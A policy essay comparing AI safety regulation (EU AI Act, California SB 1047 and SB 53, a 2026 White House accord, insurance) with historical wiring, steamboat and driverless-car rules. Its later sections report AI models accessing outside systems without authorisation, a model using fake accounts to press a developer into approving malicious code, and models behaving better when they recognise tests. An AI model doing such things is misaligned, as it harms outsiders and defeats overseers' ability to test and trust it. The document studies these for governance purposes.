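| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 23–34% | Never became law | No |
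| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 34–44% | Yes | No |
| UL 3115 | By 2026 | About 44% | No | Product certification |
| White House accord | September 2026 | At least 44% | No | Not yet |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then called the Bureau of Standards, wrote the electrical safety code of 1916. Its AI framework came out two months after ChatGPT and is probably the only early rule in the table. It advises organisations on how to find, measure and reduce the risks of the AI they build or use. NIST drafted most of it with older kinds of AI in mind, such as programs that screen job applicants, and added a supplement on chatbots and similar systems in July 2024. Nobody can pass or fail the framework because it sets no required results.

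ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies, describes how an organisation should manage AI. It calls for written policies, named people in charge, risk assessments and regular reviews. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation does these things, but the certificate does not establish how any particular product behaves. Underwriters Laboratories, by contrast, tested products before inspecting the factories that made them.

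The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and its draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added them while they were negotiating the text. The Act applies in stages. It has banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began that August. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. (Training is the process in which a model learns from data, and the number of operations is a common measure of its scale.)

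The Act's most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and policing. It requires accuracy, human oversight and good record-keeping in general terms, and relies on technical standards to define what is sufficient. European standards bodies were supposed to finish these in 2025 but missed the deadline, so the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 before companies had standards for showing compliance. The EU has since postponed the rules to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts.

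California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The developer chooses the tests that go into the plan. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Reportable incidents are similarly severe, so a false police tip would almost certainly not count.

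UL Solutions, the commercial company that grew out of Merrill's laboratory in Chicago, publishes UL 3115, a voluntary certification standard for physical products with embedded AI. *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard*, a summary on an investors' website, lists the standard's subjects as algorithmic transparency, bias, the quality of training data and human oversight. It also names two certified products, an energy management system from Qcells and a platform called Omniconn. Manufacturers know UL's mark well because it goes on about 22 billion products a year, but two certificates are too few to show whether the standard works. Transparency and bias are also much harder to measure than the number of times a lamp socket can switch before it fails.

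### An accord with dates but no test

President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

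The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

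The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a sensible target, since Claude did this on outside servers. Of the rules in the table, the accord is aimed most directly at agents.

The accord's weakness is that the companies write their own standards, and those standards are due a month after the auditors. An auditor hired in December will at first have no fixed standard to audit against. Stan also points out that the accord sets no date for finishing an audit. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The accord also has no penalty comparable to the loss of insurance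 that backed the wiring rules of 1881.

The accord is a late rule, or close to one, when measured against chatbot use, but it may well be early for agents, just as the truck brake standard of the 1970s was early for antilock systems.

### How SB 1047's two thresholds would have drifted apart

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of very large AI models to assess the models' risks and be able to shut them down completely. It would have applied only to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

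In 2024 the two tests picked out much the same models. But *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, explains that computing gets cheaper every year. It cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029.

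That is a fivefold fall in five years. If the price drops at a steady rate, the cost in millions of dollars *t* years after 2024 is

C = 155 × 5^(−t/5),

a fall of about 28% a year. It passes $100 million when 5^(t/5) = 1.55, which gives t = 1.4, so some time in 2025. From then on a developer could train a model of 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million and be exempt. The smallest model still covered would be the largest that $100 million could buy.

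| Year | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Smallest model covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations |
| 2025 | $112 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | $81 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | $59 million | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2029 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

By 2029 a developer could have trained a model more than three times the size of the 2024 limit without coming under the law. Training costs may have fallen faster than the curve suggests. The law review note reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10²⁶ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars, while the curve gives about $112 million for that year. However, the reported cost is second-hand, and the note calls it debatable.

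Despite these figures, the law would not necessarily have covered fewer models each year, because the leading companies have also been spending more, and their largest models would have stayed above both limits. The models that escaped would have been cheaper equivalents of models that had counted as dangerous a year or two before. This gap is serious if the danger comes from what a model can do, as the bill's focus on catastrophic harm implies, but it matters less if the danger comes from being the first to build something new and untested.

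Better training methods would have widened the gap, because they let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. An early version of the bill addressed this with something close to a performance standard, covering any model likely to perform as well as one above the limit. Legislators removed that provision by the summer of 2024 under pressure from technology firms. Newsom then vetoed the bill, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered.

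From 2027, the bill would have let a state agency change the limit on the number of operations, but lowering the $100 million limit would have required a new law. Lowering the operations limit alone would have achieved nothing, because the $100 million limit would still have applied.

SB 53 keeps the limit of 10²⁶ operations but drops the training-cost threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will exceed the limit, though small ones will have only light duties. The EU's limit of 10²⁵ will also cover more developers over time, and the European Commission can adjust it without new legislation. In California, a state department will recommend changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Both limits measure operations rather than abilities, so neither accounts for improvements in training methods.

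### Driverless cars, one kind of road at a time

Regulators have let driverless cars spread in stages. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public, and each permit specifies where and on what kinds of road the cars may drive. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. It did not offer freeway rides to the public until late 2025.

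The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares crashes in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even minor crashes, while human drivers leave about half of theirs unreported, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, about 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles.

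Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Chance could explain little of the difference, because with 64 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6. The results varied between cities.

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
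|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (few miles) |
| All four | 68% lower |

In its own analysis, which covers more miles, Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, as Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports. IIHS found a similar reduction of 81%.

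IIHS could calculate a crash rate per mile only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders cannot tell whether ten crashes is a good or bad record for any of the other companies. American traffic officials had the same problem before 1923.

The IIHS figures also come almost entirely from city streets, so they were poor evidence about freeways. On 18 May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company stopped its freeway service and recalled almost 3,900 cars to correct the fault. At the end of July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that freeway rides were resuming.

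On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic around the same time. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into places where people were working. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after the incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

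*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, but its cars kept running on city streets. It had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

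The DMV acted six days after the incident on Route 101, which was very quick compared with the electrical and traffic rules. It could act that quickly because the permit already treated freeways separately, so the DMV did not have to choose between banning the cars and leaving them alone. The cars already in use were no obstacle either, because Waymo runs its own fleet and can change the software in every car.

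The recall and restrictions came quickly after the May incidents and were meant to keep Waymo's cars out of construction zones, but six months later the cars drove into one again. The DMV will lift the new restriction when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. As of early December, there was no report that it had done so.

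## The argument over when to write AI safety standards

California could close its freeways to Waymo within days because a car inside a construction closure is plainly in the wrong place. There is no equally obvious test of whether a general-purpose AI model is safe. People who agree that AI needs standards disagree about when to write them. Some would wait until governments know more about how people use AI and what goes wrong. Others want binding requirements now, before AI causes irreversible harm. A third group would start with testing, incident reports and a procedure for changing the rules, then add detailed design limits when there is more evidence.

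### The case for waiting

The case for waiting mostly appears as criticism of particular bills, and it starts from how little is known about AI. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) note in *Repurposing the Wheel*, a report on a series of workshops in Washington, that AI changes quickly and that its risks depend on where people use it. A standard tied to one type of system may therefore soon be useless. They use this to explain why AI standards have been slow to appear and don't recommend waiting, but opponents of California's SB 1047 made the same point about its computing threshold.

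Uncertainty about how AI will develop is a good objection to some rules but not others. SB 1047's limits would have become outdated because they were set at a fixed training cost and number of computing operations. A duty to report accidents would stay useful much longer because it doesn't depend on how developers build their models.

Critics also worry that a bad rule will last, and they usually cite the red flag law. The worry is well founded for statutes. Of the rules compared earlier, four could be changed only by new legislation, and all four failed. There is less reason to worry about standards that a committee or agency can amend.

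Another objection is that early rules protect companies that are already large. Audits and risk assessments take a bigger share of a small firm's budget, and people who release models for anyone to modify might stop if the law made them liable for the results. The wiring rules of the 1890s give this objection some support, since they left builders with two or three patented kinds of conduit. But established industries can shape late rules too, because waiting gives them more time to organise. America's large meatpackers accepted federal inspection in 1906 once taxpayers were going to pay for it, and the remaining burdens fell hardest on small competitors.

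Finally, waiting has to do little harm, and this is the most doubtful part of the argument. Carmakers called a seat belt standard premature in 1954, but buyers learned very little from the delay until Consumers Union tested belts already on sale and most failed.

### The case for acting early

The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from a tenth to half in about three years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets American workplace rules, can take 10 to 12 years to issue a standard, according to speakers at the workshops that Narayanan and colleagues describe. An agency that started when a tenth of adults used chatbots and took that long would finish seven to nine years after half did. This delay is as much a reason to speed up the procedures as to write rules early.

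The lock-in argument applies only partly to AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, whereas old wiring stays in the walls for decades. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and businesses that build products around a model may resist changes to it.

While SB 1047 was still before the legislature, Christopher Covino wrote in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, that American policy put duties on the banks and hospitals using AI and too few on its developers. He compared this to regulating the driver and ignoring the carmaker. The comparison is fair, because American law did roughly that until the 1960s.

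Covino's model for AI standards is the regulation of the electricity grid. After the blackouts of 2003, Congress let an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, write and enforce reliability standards, subject to approval by a federal commission that can also ask for new ones. He expected companies to accept this arrangement more readily than direct regulation, and thought "the stakes are too high to hold out for flawless solutions". But the grid rules came late, after a disaster and decades of cooperation among grid operators. Those operators have good reason to want their neighbours to be careful, because a fault in one system can black out another. AI companies are rivals, and one company's carelessness is much less likely to cause losses at another.

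The most important reason to act early is to prevent irreversible harm, since people can't learn from a disaster that leaves them no second chance. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare a nuclear meltdown with an AI system that escapes control and has access to critical infrastructure. Either could do more damage than the industry responsible could pay for. They conclude that the discussion of liability must begin when the risk becomes visible, before anyone is hurt.

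The earlier worked example shows how much this can matter. Acting now prevented 70 injuries on average, and was worthwhile if a wrong rule would do less harm than about 233 injuries. Now add a disaster as bad as a million injuries, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year. Over a three-year wait, the expected loss is 3,000 injuries. If acting now cut that chance by a tenth on average, it would prevent another 300, and the break-even cost would rise to

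(70 + 300)/0.3 ≈ 1,233 injuries.

The result depends almost entirely on guesses about how likely the disaster is and how much the rule would do to prevent it. If the rule would do nothing to prevent the disaster, the break-even cost stays at 233, however terrible the disaster is. Advocates of early action therefore need to identify a rule that works, not just a frightening risk.

### The case for evidence and procedures first

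In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks nobody can yet write a safety rule for the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. She argues that companies, scientists and governments lack a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies do about it and how well their efforts work. Companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an auditor to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce the missing evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

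She argues for publication on practical grounds. Rival companies find it hard to share details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they mostly learn from what others publish. Publication would bring outside scientists, who have less to gain from speed, into the debate. It would also let readers judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

In the meantime, Cotra thinks companies should slow down when safety requires it. She expects that the industry will eventually need enforceable standards, including international ones.

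Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, takes a similar position. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help companies develop practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not want to impose requirements. Voluntary practices may still acquire legal force. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, and Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 decision against a tugboat that had no working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one.

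Companies and governments could collect incident records now. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter said that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the work involved. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While preparing material for METR, it found a fourth case in transcripts it had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

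Putting evidence first can amount to mere delay if there is no date or trigger for binding limits. The Bureau of Standards avoided this in 1916 by issuing complete electrical safety rules for trial use, so it gathered evidence about actual rules.

The other difficulty is access to evidence. METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and could share its main conclusions freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions defeat much of what Cotra wants from publication, though the company's concern is legitimate. If companies can decide what outsiders publish, a policy of gathering evidence first probably needs an early law on disclosure.

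### Steamboats, red flags and other lessons from history

The main historical lesson in the law review note on how SB 1047's two thresholds would diverge comes from steamboats. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. That year Congress required inspections for sound hulls, safe boilers and "suitable" lifeboats, but left each inspector to decide what those terms meant. In 1852, just 33 days after another disaster, Congress passed a much more detailed law that listed permitted boiler materials and required a water-pressure test and licences for pilots and engineers.

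Local enforcement stayed weak. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* sailed with a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers, and more than 1,700 people died when the boiler exploded. Congress created a central inspection service with uniform standards in 1871.

This history is useful, but it offers little evidence about acting too early, because the first of these laws came 31 years after Robert Fulton's steamboat began running on the Hudson in 1807. That 1838 law failed because it was vague, and the law Congress wrote in a hurry in 1852 worked better.

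The note also criticizes SB 1047 for opposite faults. It compares the bill's delegation of details to an agency with the vagueness of 1838, and its fixed definitions with the red flag law. The two criticisms are compatible only if the remedy is a detailed rule that somebody can easily change. The National Electrical Code was such a rule, but its writers depended on the kind of delegation that the note criticizes.

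The note is less reliable on the red flag law itself. It dates the end of the flag requirement eighteen years too late for England and repeats the doubtful claim that the law lost Britain its lead in cars. It also treats small engines as something experts in 1865 could not easily have foreseen, although Parliament had set a separate class for light engines in 1861.

Some AI governance researchers draw on early electricity instead, and conclude that experts have unusual influence while the rules are new. The wiring codes support this conclusion. The researchers also warn that companies will use accidents to attack competitors, as Edison did when he cited deaths from overhead wires to argue against high voltages. But the engineers who wrote Britain's wiring rules of 1882 seem to have acted on their own initiative, although in one version of the story Parliament asked them for the rules. The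 episode is therefore a better precedent for professionals organising themselves than for early government action.

The workshops that Narayanan and colleagues describe covered banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices, but not electricity or cars. One lesson from banking is that if a standard permits a range of debt levels, banks usually choose the riskiest level allowed because it is the most profitable. AI developers are likely to do something similar if a standard lets them choose within a range.

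### Insurers as writers of AI standards

The New York fire insurers' success with wiring inspired the business plan of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The startup offers standards for AI agents, audits against those standards, and liability insurance (Fortune, 2025). Trout, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, argues more generally that insurers can reward careful companies and penalize careless ones. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, insurers can make a safety standard a condition of cover, charge less for safer practices, inspect or monitor their customers, and refuse claims from those who break the terms. New York's insurers used much the same methods in the 1880s.

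AIUC would profit if this plan succeeded, because it sells all three services. Its founders may also deal with organisations where they used to work. Rune Kvist was an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer (Insurance Journal, 2025). These ties bring expertise as well as a conflict of interest. Underwriters Laboratories had a conflict too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the insurers' laboratories protected the industry's profits as well as American cities. But the insurers on Underwriters Laboratories' councils had to pay for the fires. Trout describes AIUC's standards and risk models as tools for insurers generally, so AIUC's own incentive to be strict depends on how much of the losses it bears itself.

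AIUC's press release *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* claims that insurers dealt with fire, electricity and cars "before regulators could catch up". This is mostly right for electricity, since insurers wrote wiring rules before nearly all city and state law and paid to start Merrill's laboratory.

The claim is wrong about cars. Insurers did not lead the early crash research, and the seat belt standard they helped propose in 1954 came to nothing. Cars had reached mass adoption decades before insurers' crash tests, so Kvist is wrong to say in Fortune that those tests created the modern car industry.

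The press release also credits Benjamin Franklin with the country's first mutual fire insurance company, but Charleston had one in the 1730s, which a great fire ruined in 1740. Its failure shows why insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 buildings, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million fire in a year. It expects ten fires a year, and with $20 million in hand it would run short less than once in 500 years. Now suppose it covers 1,000 companies that all depend on one AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that the model fails and costs every company $1 million. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but in a year when the model fails, the insurer needs $1 billion.

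AI losses could well resemble the second case. Narayanan and colleagues point out that flaws in a general-purpose model pass to the products built on it. Fire insurers also faced many losses at once, as in the Chicago and Boston fires, but they could limit this risk by spreading their policies over many cities. Doing the same would help AI insurers little if customers in every city use the same model.

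Some supporters of insurance accept that it can't cover the worst outcomes. They suggest that private insurers carry roughly the first $10 billion of losses, with the government as a backstop. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did something comparable for nuclear power by limiting liability to the insurance available. Kierans and colleagues stress that capping liability does not limit the damage. A cap also means that premiums stop reflecting the largest losses, which worry people most.

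### Why a model is harder to test than a fuse

A fuse that passed testing in Merrill's laboratory melted at about the same current in a house, and the next one off the production line was nearly identical. An AI model may not behave in use as it did in testing, and its developer may alter it many times after release, so later versions may differ from the one tested.

Medical devices are a closer comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a device faster if it is substantially equivalent to an approved one. Each small change may be harmless, but after enough of them the device can be quite unlike the one that was tested. Regulators call this *predicate creep*. If each update raised the rate of a dangerous fault by 5%, too little for most tests to detect, fifteen updates would more than double it (1.05¹⁵ = 2.08).

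Narayanan and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI, because the effects of changing a model's training data or size are poorly understood. They want US agencies to review important systems at least once a year and after any significant change. Underwriters Laboratories was stricter and forbade changes without its consent. Applied to AI, that rule would also delay updates that correct faults.

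Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour in 96% of cases. Anthropic used a narrower measure. It looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post in which cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

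Without that estimate, the possible error is very large. Let *r* be the rate at which a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and *s* the share of tests in which it recognises the test and behaves well for that reason. Testers will then observe a rate of only

(1 − s)r.

The true rate is 1.75 times the observed rate if *s* is 0.43, and 25 times if *s* is 0.96. Both are worst cases, because a model that suspects a test may still act as it otherwise would have.

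During an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Later models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether they did so because of improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The same incident shows that testing AI can endanger outsiders, a risk that testing a fuse did not carry. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume.

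### What METR could establish about Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to draw a conclusion about safety from such tests. One part covers *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It adds that its safeguards would probably limit the damage. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that the models have stronger hidden abilities, or are more aware of being tested, than Anthropic believes.

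Anthropic rated this risk as low. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had rated it "very low" six months earlier.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

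The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One difficulty is that, according to the blogger's summary, Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, which means that models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished by the tests.

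A binding limit on misalignment would need much better measurements than these. Without them, it would be what the electricity section calls a performance standard without a reliable test. Rules about precautions depend less on such measurements. For example, a regulator doesn't need to know how well aligned a model is to require developers to restrict internet access during tests. Monitoring is a harder case because several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, according to AISI.

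### Where the comparison with wiring still holds

New York's insurers also lacked good measurements when they wrote their rules in 1881. They didn't know how often each kind of fault started a fire, and their loss records were thinner than people now assume. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was far more thorough, although it covered only the company's own files. The larger difference is that the insurers could rely on the known physics of how wires heat up, while AI developers have no equally dependable theory for predicting what a new model will do.

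The way people write and correct rules carries over better to AI. People who installed, insured and inspected electrical systems wrote the wiring codes. The cybersecurity experts at the 2022 workshops favoured updating standards a little at a time as threats change. Underwriters Laboratories sent inspectors back to the factories after learning that testing a sample was not enough, which is a good precedent for testing AI models again after release.

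Outside criticism can already get a safety argument changed. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's previous risk report (METR, 2026). The second took account of planned revisions, and METR said it expected Anthropic to update the public text to match. Anthropic still made the final decision about its own report, whereas at the 1896 wiring conference the manufacturers were to have a voice in the permanent organisation but no vote on the rules.
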